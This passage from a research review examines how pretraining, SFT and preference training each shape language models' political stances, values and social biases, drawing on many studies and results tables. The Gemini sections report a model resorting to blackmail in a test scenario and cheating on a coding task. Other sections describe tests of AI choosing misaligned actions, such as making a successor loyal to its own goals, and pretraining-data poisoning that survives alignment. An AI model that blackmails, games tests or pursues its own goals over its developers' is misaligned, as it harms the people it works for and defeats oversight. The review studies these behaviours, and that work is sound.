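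Bhatia and colleagues then trained the WildChat version of Llama on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model rated the answers. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is similar to DPO, but it has no reference policy and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. They conclude that this stage rarely changes the values set by SFT.

The table gives the change in each stance, in percentage points, for the three topics they report in detail:

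| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| | Neutral | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| | Oppose | +1 | +6 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| | Neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| | Oppose | 0 | +10 | −1 |
| Climate action | Support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| | Neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |
| | Oppose | −1 | +10 | −3 |

Many of these changes are small, but the 27-point change is large, and neutrality fell in all nine cases. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a narrow "value gap", in which the chosen and rejected answers in a pair usually take about the same stance. They measured this gap in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and found little difference in most pairs. This fits the theory, in which training doesn't change whatever the reward doesn't respond to, but it doesn't explain why neutrality fell every time. Raters may have preferred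 answers that engaged with the question, which are more likely than refusals to take a side.

### When the preference data take sides

To test whether the narrow gap was the cause, Bhatia and colleagues built preference data with a wide gap. They took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had a large Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting the relevant value and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset, they always labeled the supporting answer as chosen, and in the other they swapped the labels.

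The next table shows how far the rewarded stance rose, in percentage points, when they trained the same Llama model on each version:

| Topic | Rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Climate action | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| | Oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

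Preference training can therefore overturn a stance that SFT has set, provided the data consistently favour another one. Bhatia and colleagues describe DPO as strengthening stances the model already tends to take and only partly instilling those it lacks. That description fits their immigration result, where opposition rose by 46 points without becoming the main stance, but not their abortion result, where opposition rose by 90 points, from at most 10%, and became nearly the only stance the model took.

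They attribute PPO's small effect to the penalty for leaving the reference policy, but the penalty is probably not the whole explanation. They set β at 0.05, and at the theoretical optimum for that β, a reward gap of only 0.1 points would raise a stance from 10% of answers to 45%. More likely, training stopped far short of the optimum, or the reward model barely distinguished between stances in the answers the policy wrote.

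PPO also had a much larger effect when training started from an Alpaca-tuned model. Rewarding opposition raised it by 16 to 54 points, depending on the topic. The paper reports identical changes for Llama and Qwen here, so one set is probably a copying error. Rewarding support raised support by at most 11 points.

SimPO's results also count against the penalty as the main explanation. SimPO has no reference policy to limit how far the model changes, yet it raised opposition by no more than 4 points on any of the 11 topics. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may matter more. Bhatia and colleagues followed published recommendations for each method, which made DPO's learning rate 20 times as high as SimPO's or PPO's. The experiment compares three recipes that developers use, but it can't show that DPO's stronger effect comes from its formula.

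The effect of β in DPO is also unclear. With PPO, a smaller β allowed more drift from the reference policy, as the theory predicts. With DPO, according to the paper's text, a smaller β kept the model closer to the reference policy. That contradicts β's role in the DPO objective, so the description may be a mistake.

Bhatia and colleagues studied post-training and left the role of pretraining to later work, but their results contain some evidence about it. They ran the same tests on Llama and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, with the same SFT data, preference data and settings. When DPO rewarded support, support rose by an average of 42 points in Llama and 44 in Qwen across the 11 topics. When it rewarded opposition, opposition rose by an average of 49 points in Llama and only 23 in Qwen. Llama's opposition rose more than Qwen's on every topic, and on climate action it rose by 57 points compared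 with Qwen's 8. The two models therefore responded differently to DPO even after SFT on identical data.

### Do different starting models converge?

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, varied both the starting model and the preference data. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with either DPO or PPO, for a total of eight combinations.

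They measured how each model balances honesty against kindness. In a typical question, somebody has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it one to five stars, and the model picks what the speaker would say from eight options such as "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a formula that psychologists had developed for human politeness:

$$P(u\mid s)\propto\exp\!\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}\,]\big)$$

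Here $u$ is the remark and $s$ is the speaker's true opinion. $U_{\text{inf}}$ is high when the listener can work out the true rating from the remark, and $U_{\text{soc}}$ is high when the remark suggests a good rating. $U_{\text{pre}}$ is high when the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. That balance is a separate quantity, φ, which runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). The three ω weights set how much each aim counts, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best remark.

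As expected, training on UltraFeedback, whose ratings cover truthfulness and honesty, increased the weight models gave to information, while training on HH-RLHF, which emphasizes harmlessness, increased the weight they gave to the listener's feelings. But with either dataset and either method, the Qwen-based models gave information more weight than the Llama-based ones did. Most of the change came in the first quarter of preference training, and the two families didn't converge afterwards.

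φ was the exception. PPO brought it to about 0.7 in all four of its combinations, while under DPO it rose almost to 1 in Qwen and stayed more balanced in Llama. The PPO results may be so similar because Murthy and colleagues used the same ready-made reward model, ArmoRM, in every PPO run, so all four models were trained on the same reward even when the dataset changed.

Murthy and colleagues attribute the lasting differences to "the choice of base model and pretraining data". But both starting models had already been through their companies' own post-training, so the experiment can't separate its effects from those of pretraining. They also gave every model a round of SFT on the preferred answers before preference training, and they note that this shared step may have made the families more alike. The test was short, with one pass through the data at each stage, and it covered a narrow kind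 of judgement. Within those limits, it shows that a difference between starting models can remain after two rounds of identical training.

### Gemini and OLMo 3

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, supports the importance of SFT, though less directly than its title suggests. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, using Gemini's own data, and compared them with the released models, which also went through reinforcement learning and other stages. The SFT-only and released versions scored similarly on tests of behaviors including refusing harmful requests, wrongly refusing harmless ones, cheating on a programming task and recognizing that they were being tested.

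This is good evidence that Gemini's later stages did little to change these behaviours. It doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because the comparison has no score for the pretrained models alone. The team credits the two stages together and cautions against applying the finding to other model families.

The same team came closer to separating the stages in Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026). They studied three habits that Gemini 3 Flash has after SFT and OLMo 3 lacks: doubting that the year is 2026, expressing distress when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data, varying only which model wrote the answers.

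The confusion about dates and the blackmail both remained when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the SFT answers. Both largely disappeared with OLMo's original answers, which two other companies' reasoning models had written, so pretraining hadn't fixed either habit in place. Distress fell when the prompts changed but hardly depended on which model wrote the answers. The pretrained Gemini still showed more distress than the pretrained OLMo after identical SFT, so distress, at least, seems to come partly from pretraining.

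In the same experiment, about 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo's removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The remaining Gemini answers were enough to produce the confusion, even though they didn't mention dates. Likewise, replacing the answers to prompts that led to role-play, about 5% of the total, removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Filtering out visible examples of a bias may therefore fail even when replacing them with good answers works.

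Preference training did change OLMo 3's values. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tracked the 7-billion-parameter version through its published training stages and found that safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. A longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, measured the model after pretraining, two rounds of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and found the largest changes in SFT and DPO.

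This preference data came from a real developer and lacked the artificial value gap that Bhatia and colleagues built. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy rose at this same stage, and they traced the rise to the models behind the chosen and rejected answers. Preference pairs can evidently look neutral on a value and still shift the model on it. Sun and colleagues could predict much of the change before training (a rank correlation of 0.74) by comparing the model's internal activations on the chosen and rejected answers. Reading the answers for their stance, as Bhatia and colleagues did, may miss differences that the model learns from.

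### Reconciling the results

The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because they address different questions. Itzhak and colleagues looked at which finished models resemble each other, while Bhatia and colleagues measured how far one model moves. Suppose one pretrained model favours a sure payoff in 10% of cases where it shouldn't, another does so in 50%, and the same SFT adds 30 percentage points to both. Tracking either model would correctly show a large effect of SFT, and comparing the finished models, at 40% and 80%, would correctly show that the whole difference between them came from pretraining.

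They also measured different kinds of bias. WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers about immigration and abortion, so SFT shows the model directly what stance to take. The anchoring test puts an irrelevant number in a question about budgets, and few instruction datasets show how to respond to that. When the examples don't cover a behaviour, the model has to generalize, and its pretraining has more influence on how it does. The swaps with Gemini only partly fit this explanation, because the confusion about dates came back even after the team had deleted the prompts about dates.

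The contrast between UltraFeedback and the synthetic pairs suggests that preference training, like SFT, shifts the traits that differ between preferred and rejected responses, whether or not anyone intended the difference.

A full design would cross all three stages. Two pretrained models, two SFT datasets and two preference datasets make eight combinations, or 24 finished models with three seeds each. The two pretrained models should share an architecture and differ only in their pretraining text. Researchers should test for some biases that the SFT data address and some that the data don't, and repeat the tests after every stage, starting with pretraining.

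Such a design would measure the influence of each stage on the same scale. The effect of pretraining, for example, would be the average bias of the 12 models with one pretraining minus that of the 12 with the other. The design would also show whether the stages interact. In the runs by Bhatia and colleagues, DPO raised opposition to climate action by about 32 points on average, but that average does not describe the change in either Llama or Qwen. If interactions of that size are common, no single share of a bias can be attributed to pretraining, because the share depends on what the later stages do.

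Their runs already come close to this design for political stances, with two model families, two SFT datasets and two opposite sets of preference labels. What they lack is control over pretraining, since Llama and Qwen differ in far more than their text. (The duplicated figures also rule out comparing the two families from the Alpaca starting point.)

Even the full design would not test whether biases carry through the reward model's starting weights unless the researchers also varied those weights. In PPO runs, the reward model usually comes from the same family as the policy, so changing the pretrained model changes both. Training each policy twice, once against a reward model from its own family and once against one from the other family, would separate the two effects but would double the number of PPO runs.

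## Experiments: changing the pretraining data and following the effect through alignment

Comparing existing models such as Llama and Qwen can't isolate the influence of their pretraining text. In a more direct experiment, researchers pretrain two copies of one model, changing only the data, then put both through identical later stages and measure them before and after those stages. Any difference between the finished models comes from the data or from chance. If the changed data shifts a behaviour by 30 percentage points in the base model and the finished models differ by 12 points, 40% of the effect remains.

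Few researchers run these experiments, because they require paying for pretraining several times. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* that each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, or more than two years on a single chip. They could afford only one run for each version of the data, so they don't know how much two runs on the same data would differ. Many researchers use a cheaper substitute called midtraining, which adds the new documents near the end of pretraining or to a finished base model. Midtraining can show whether such documents steer a model, but the documents are concentrated at the end, where they may have more influence than the same text scattered across a web crawl.

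### Feedback during pretraining or afterwards

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model should learn preferences while it learns language or afterwards. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens of text. They used automatic scorers in place of human raters. One estimated how toxic each sentence was, another counted personal details such as email addresses, and a third counted breaches of a Python style guide.

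The best method overall kept the objectionable text but put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence. When the researchers generated text starting from the "good" marker, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

For comparison, they pretrained other models in the ordinary way and introduced feedback only for the last half or the last tenth of the data. On personal details, the model with feedback throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the model that started halfway and 0.0023 for the one that started at the last tenth. But the models that started late also received less feedback in total, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. None of the models went through a later alignment stage, so the study can't show how much of the effect of changing pretraining would survive alignment.

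### Harmful text, rewritten or removed

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added a training stage after pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often each one complied with harmful requests. To alter the pretraining data, they had a language model rewrite harmful web pages with explanations and context, turned the worst pages into moral lessons and dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and inserted a warning tag into harmful passages.

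Before any fine-tuning, the standard model complied with 44% of harmful prompts and the altered one with 11%. Both then went through SFT that included examples of refusals, and the paper describes the rates afterwards as near zero for every model. But it also says the standard model's rate later "nearly quadrupled" to 38.8%, which implies a rate closer to 10% after SFT. On this measure, little or none of the original difference remained.

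The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The standard model's rate rose to 38.8%, while the altered model's rose only to 8.4%. SFT had evidently hidden the difference between the two base models without removing it, so testing only the finished models would not have revealed it.

Pretraining doesn't account for all of that gap, because the models with warning tags also saw tagged examples during SFT. A version with the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, but without the tags, reached 20.0%. A cleaner estimate of pretraining's effect is therefore about 19 points rather than 30.

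Simply removing harmful text backfired. A model trained only on the pages rated safest reached 43.8% after the mathematics training, worse than the standard model. Google DeepMind's team found something similar with Gemini's SFT data, where replacing answers worked but deleting them didn't. Timing also mattered in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), where models that used ordinary text generation were safest after harmless fine-tuning if the safety data was introduced about a fifth of the way through pretraining rather than at the start.

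Maini and colleagues used no preference data, so their results concern SFT only.

### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Tice and colleagues included a preference stage in their experiments, which tested whether AI models learn to misbehave from the many web pages that describe AI systems deceiving or overpowering people. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens. For one version, they filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. For others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well or badly in high-stakes situations.

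The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own goals. The researchers then gave every model the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions that the synthetic documents covered:

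| Pretraining data | Base model | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO, told "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Good AI added at the very end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% |
| Bad AI added at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% |

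Adding good examples throughout pretraining lowered the base model's rate by 35.5 points. After SFT and DPO, the difference from the unfiltered model was 21.7 points, so 61% of the effect remained. With the "AI assistant" prompt, 81% remained. This may be the fairer comparison, since the questions for the base models also began with a statement that the model was an AI. For the filtered model, 30% or 70% of the effect remained, depending on the prompt.

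The good examples also helped on 1,503 questions that the synthetic documents didn't cover. The effect on these questions was 33.7 points before the later stages and 19.6 points after them, without a system prompt.

Bad examples had a less predictable effect. When Tice and colleagues added them throughout pretraining, the base model was 6 points worse than the unfiltered one, but the finished model was 8 points better. When they added them only at the very end, the finished model was 11 points worse. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. That is plausible, but the model's rate had already fallen during the last part of pretraining, while it was still getting bad examples. They have no good explanation for that fall. With only one run per version, the results could also be due to chance.

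The effect also seems narrow. The researchers generated thousands of synthetic documents for each question they covered, so the training text closely resembled the test. Training on public-domain novels rewritten to include a friendly AI companion had a much smaller effect. On a standard personality test, the base models barely differed in traits such as extraversion and agreeableness.

All the models went through DPO on the same preference pairs, which other models had written. The changed pretraining text could therefore affect the finished model only through the policy's starting weights and the reference policy. If a developer also collected candidate answers from each model and built a reward model from that same model, the text could influence the result through those answers and the reward model too, so this experiment may understate how much of the effect survives in a full RLHF pipeline.

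### Products, politics and animals

Refusals and power-seeking differ greatly from the social and political leanings that most discussions of bias concern. The experiment closest to those leanings that includes a preference stage is about brands and simple facts. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted conversations. In these conversations, an assistant always preferred one product to a rival (HP printers to Epson, for instance) or always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison.

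After SFT and DPO, the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to two opposing answers. For both products and facts, models trained on the planted text still favoured the planted side more often than models trained without it. The paper reports this only for finished models, so it doesn't show what share of the effect survived. But it shows that a slight, arbitrary preference can outlast preference training that wasn't aimed at it.

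No published study appears to have changed the political content of pretraining data and then measured the model after preference training. Comparable experiments on gender, race or culture are rare, if they exist at all. The evidence on politics is correlational. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset it examined, and an average correlation of 0.88 between the stances in the training data and the models' stances. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.91 in the base model and 0.96 after SFT. This fits the idea that political leanings form in pretraining, but the pretraining and SFT data lean the same way, so the correlations don't show how much each contributes.

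In the nearest study of moral values, *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an already pretrained model, on about 3,000 synthetic documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals. The resulting model scored 77% on their test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers, which may explain much of the gap. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

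### Would a larger alignment budget erase the effect?

Post-training at the largest developers is far more extensive than in these experiments, so effects that shrink in a small pipeline might vanish in a large one. Tice and colleagues' results give this objection some support. The ordinary OLMo 3 7B, which was not trained on their synthetic documents, chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% of their best unfiltered model. But OLMo 3 also had different and much longer pretraining, so its post-training may not explain this result.

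OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this more directly. Researchers trained copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good or bad examples, then applied SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less than Tice and colleagues had found. On five of seven tests in chat form, whether the examples had been good or bad made little difference. On tests in which the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly from those of a model trained on neither kind.

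OpenAI deliberately left out safety and preference training, so the experiment doesn't show how that training would have changed the result. It is still strong evidence against a broad effect, because most of the difference disappeared outside the original questions even though none of the later training targeted that difference.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied which kinds of later training erase the effects of earlier training. They gave models with up to 110 billion parameters an invented task, assigning crews to trading ships, in which the models could choose a crew by the rules of a charter or by price. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on ordinary instruction data, and finally on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the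 charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured price over the charter. This reversed a preference that had persisted through about 100 million tokens of ordinary instruction data. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. In a different model, with examples that favoured neither motive, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from single runs, and none of the models had RLHF.

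Some evidence suggests that more alignment data doesn't always erase the effect. Anthropic trained models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then increased the later alignment data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The models that had seen the documents behaved better at every size. But both stages trained the models toward the same behavior, so this shows only that midtraining can add to later training, and doesn't test whether its effect survives later training that opposes it. Baines and colleagues also cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as finding that improvements from documents about Claude's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning.

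The amount of later training therefore seems to matter less than whether its examples bear on the behaviour. Refusal training nearly eliminated the visible difference in Maini and colleagues' models, and a few contrary examples overrode the charter, while Zhang and colleagues' planted preferences survived training on preference data that had little to do with printers. This matches the theory for leanings that don't affect the reward. The animal study and OpenAI's tests are the main exceptions, since unrelated training eroded those effects. Both added their documents after ordinary pretraining, and a leaning present throughout the pretraining text might last longer. Nobody has yet tested that for a social or political bias.

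## Before-and-after measurements of social bias

Most of the evidence on race and gender comes from a design that needs less compute. Researchers measure a model's bias before and after alignment, using either an existing model or one they lightly train themselves. The result often depends on whether they measure overt or covert bias. Overt bias appears in what a model says about a group when the prompt names the group. Covert bias appears in how the model treats text that signals the group without naming it, for example through dialect.

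### Matched-guise probing

Sociolinguists measure covert attitudes with the matched-guise technique, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each paired with a translation into Standard American English (SAE). One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

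The researchers put each version into the same prompt, such as "a person who says ... tends to be", and record the probability of each trait word that could come next. With invented probabilities, the comparison looks like this:

| Trait | After the AAE version | After the SAE version | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lazy" | 0.30% | 0.20% | 0.41 |
| "intelligent" | 0.20% | 0.25% | −0.22 |

A trait's association score is the average of this log-ratio over all the pairs:

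$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid \text{AAE}_i)}{P(x\mid \text{SAE}_i)}$$

A positive score means the model links the trait more strongly to the AAE writer. To measure overt bias, the researchers replace the tweets with the words "Black" and "White" and calculate the same score.

In the older models tested, including GPT-2 and T5, the traits most strongly linked to African American English (AAE) included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted AAE writers 68.7% of the time and writers of Standardized American English 62.1%.

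### GPT-3 before and after human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no human-feedback training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They took the five traits each model linked most strongly to African Americans and averaged how favourable people consider those traits, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only dialect signalled the group, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

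This is the origin of the often-repeated finding that human feedback improves what a model says about a group but not how it treats the group's speech. Hofmann and colleagues write that the training widens the gap between overt and covert attitudes. The gap widened because overt attitudes improved, while the change in covert attitudes was not statistically significant.

The comparison used only nine prompts per model. The strength of the covert stereotypes rose from 0.153 to 0.187, but a rough calculation from the reported spread suggests the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about a sixth to a rise of about 60%. The comparison could therefore have missed a small improvement, but a large one is unlikely. GPT-3.5 had almost certainly been through supervised fine-tuning too, so the comparison measures the effect of post-training as a whole.

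Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that developers know about overt racism and train against it, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and SAE speakers equally. This matches what the theory predicts for biases that don't affect the reward.

### Three kinds of preference training on Llama 3

In a comparison of two OpenAI models, the training data is unknown. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran the preference training themselves. They started from the pretrained Llama 3 8B, used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and tried DPO, ORPO and RLOO. ORPO, like DPO, learns directly from preference pairs, but it has no reference policy. RLOO is reinforcement learning against a reward model, and it measures each answer's reward relative to the average for other answers to the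 same prompt.

The table gives their covert association scores, averaged over matched and unmatched tweets. The gap columns, calculated from their averages, show how much more strongly a model links AAE to unfavourable traits than to favourable ones, and to low-prestige jobs than to high-prestige ones.

| Model | Unfavourable traits | Favourable traits | Trait gap | Job gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
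| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| After DPO | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| After ORPO | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| After RLOO | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (Meta's own) | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

A score of 0.35 means a typical unfavourable trait was about 1.4 times as likely after AAE text as after SAE text. After DPO, the ratio was about 1.7.

Barnhart and colleagues call the changes marginal because Llama 3 kept the same overall pattern under every method, linking both very unfavourable and very favourable traits to AAE and neutral traits to SAE. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues (2024) concluded that preference training mostly worsened the biases or left them relatively unchanged. The averages fit that conclusion better, since both gaps widened under all three methods, though only slightly under RLOO,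 and DPO roughly quadrupled the gap for jobs.

Meta's Instruct version, which went through far more post-training, has a wider gap than the base model between AAE's links to favourable and unfavourable traits. Its link to unfavourable traits is less than half the base model's, which on its own would make it look like the least biased model in the table, but its link to favourable traits fell further.

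Barnhart and colleagues trained the models lightly, using LoRA and mostly making one pass through the data. One of two reward models scored the ORPO and RLOO models slightly below the untrained Llama 3, and the other's scores showed little or no gain. Overt bias didn't reliably improve either. The same trait gap, measured with racial terms in place of tweets, went from 0.18 to 0.24 after DPO and 0.14 after RLOO, and only ORPO reversed it. These scores are noisy because they rest on a handful of racial terms. Because the training didn't reliably reduce overt bias, it is a weak test of whether preference training can change covert bias.

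Barnhart and colleagues also tried three variations of DPO: training for three passes, using PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset from Peking University), and using 200,000 comparisons from the OLMo project. The general pattern remained each time. They then had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 HH-RLHF examples into AAE, in case the model needed more exposure to the dialect. Training on these translations shifted traits in general towards AAE but didn't flatten the pattern. This is unsurprising if both answers in each pair were in AAE, because choosing between them doesn't teach a model to treat two dialects alike. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern of covert bias, which changed even less than Llama 3's.

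In one run, Barnhart and colleagues gave Llama 3 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 100,000 examples of instructions and answers before applying DPO. DPO then shifted the model's trait scores on matched tweets by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.18 without SFT. They conclude that SFT "calcifies" biases, or fixes them in place, which would fit Bhatia and colleagues' finding that ordinary preference data seldom changes the stances set by SFT.

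Their training settings suggest a simpler explanation. The run with SFT used batches of 16 examples and the run without it used batches of 8, so DPO made about half as many updates to the fine-tuned model. The two runs also used different optimizers. The Mistral run, which also shifted little, used batches of 16 too. The smaller shift also doesn't show that SFT entrenched dialect bias, or made it harder to remove, because training on HH-RLHF wasn't an attempt to remove it.

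### Gender-diverse people

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues, 2025) measured a different bias in 16 public models: four pretrained models, each in its original form, after SFT, after DPO alone, and after SFT followed by DPO. The preference data combined HH-RLHF, OASST1 (crowdsourced conversations) and SHP (from Reddit). DPO used a β of 0.1.

The researchers gave each model the start of a sentence in which somebody discloses a gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and let it continue. A classifier then judged whether the continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows the percentage of negative continuations for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people minus the percentage for people with binary identities:

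| Pretrained model | Base | SFT | DPO alone | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone reduced the gap in both Pythia models, left it about the same in Llama 7B, and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. SFT followed by DPO, the usual order, increased the gap in three of the four models.

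These figures suggest that the later stages determine the outcome, although the paper's title implies that the base model does. The base models' gaps ranged from 3.9 to 14.7 points, but after SFT and DPO all four were between 13.1 and 15.5. Llama 13B started with the smallest gap and acquired most of its final one during SFT. Pretraining can't account for that rise, though it may have affected how the model responded to the same data.

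Ovalle and colleagues suspect that the preference data contributes to the bias. They found about 1,300 examples in it that mention gender-diverse people, most of them from SHP, where Reddit users argue over subjects such as transgender athletes. SFT on preference data trains a model to imitate the chosen answers and doesn't use the rejected ones, so the model can learn to reproduce any stigma in the chosen answers. The researchers didn't test this explanation by removing those examples.

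The results also depend on what the classifier counts as negative. In one pair of examples, the base Llama 13B described a person's transition as slow but important, and the DPO version described the person as afraid of being fired if their bosses found out. The classifier marked the second as negative without distinguishing whether it was a stereotype of tragedy or a plausible account of discrimination, and it could be either.

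**Reading bias from DPO's implicit reward.** Ovalle and colleagues also calculated the reward implied by DPO training, using the plain log-ratio that Christian and colleagues started from when they compared Gemma and Llama. Here the ratio compares a text's probability under the trained policy and the reference policy, so a text has a higher reward if training raised its probability more, or lowered it less. The researchers used 15,600 pairs of stigmatizing sentences from WinoQueer, a benchmark built with the LGBTQ+ community. For example, one sentence might call transgender people unfit for professional work, and the other would make the same claim about a binary-gender group. If training had treated the groups alike, the sentence about gender-diverse people would get the higher reward about half the time. It did so 51% to 92% of the time across the eight DPO models, and significantly more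 than half the time in seven of them.

These percentages measure how training changed the sentences' probabilities, which can differ from how likely the sentences are under the finished model. Suppose DPO halves the probability of the sentence about transgender people and cuts the other's to a tenth. The log-ratios are −0.69 and −2.30, so the first sentence gets the higher reward even though training made both less likely.

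The two measures also differ on which training route is worse. For three of the four pretrained models, DPO alone produced a smaller gap in the continuations than SFT followed by DPO, but a stronger preference for the stigmatizing sentences. The implicit reward also shows little direct inheritance. In the Llama models, the reference policy's preference within a pair correlated only weakly with the trained policy's choice (0.08 to 0.21), and in the Pythia models the correlation was close to zero or negative.

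Developers would probably have missed these problems. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the documentation for 15 leading model families and found that the five usual bias benchmarks all cover men and women, but only two include some gender-diverse identities. Only the documentation for Claude models described a check for bias on held-out preference data.

### Passing the explicit tests

Covert bias can also appear without dialect cues. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first confirmed that GPT-4 does well on standard tests. When asked ambiguous questions that invite a stereotype, it correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information. They then gave it a list of words and asked it to write "black" or "white" after each. In one typical response, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white"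 and all eight unpleasant ones to "black".

Bai and colleagues found biased associations across eight aligned models for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models' decisions were biased in similar ways. For example, when GPT-4 was asked which member of a couple, Julia or Ben, should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management, it tended to give weddings to Julia and management to Ben. It was less biased when it assessed one person at a time. Bai and colleagues suggest that preference training may have amplified bias in comparisons, because annotators also compare answers, but they did not test this explanation against base models.

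*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 70B. On explicit questions, the base model agreed with statements linking "black" to weapons, guilt or negative traits 49.6% of the time, and the Instruct version 8.1%. On word-association prompts, where an unbiased model would make the stereotyped pairing half the time, the base model made it 64.1% of the time and the Instruct version 91.4%.

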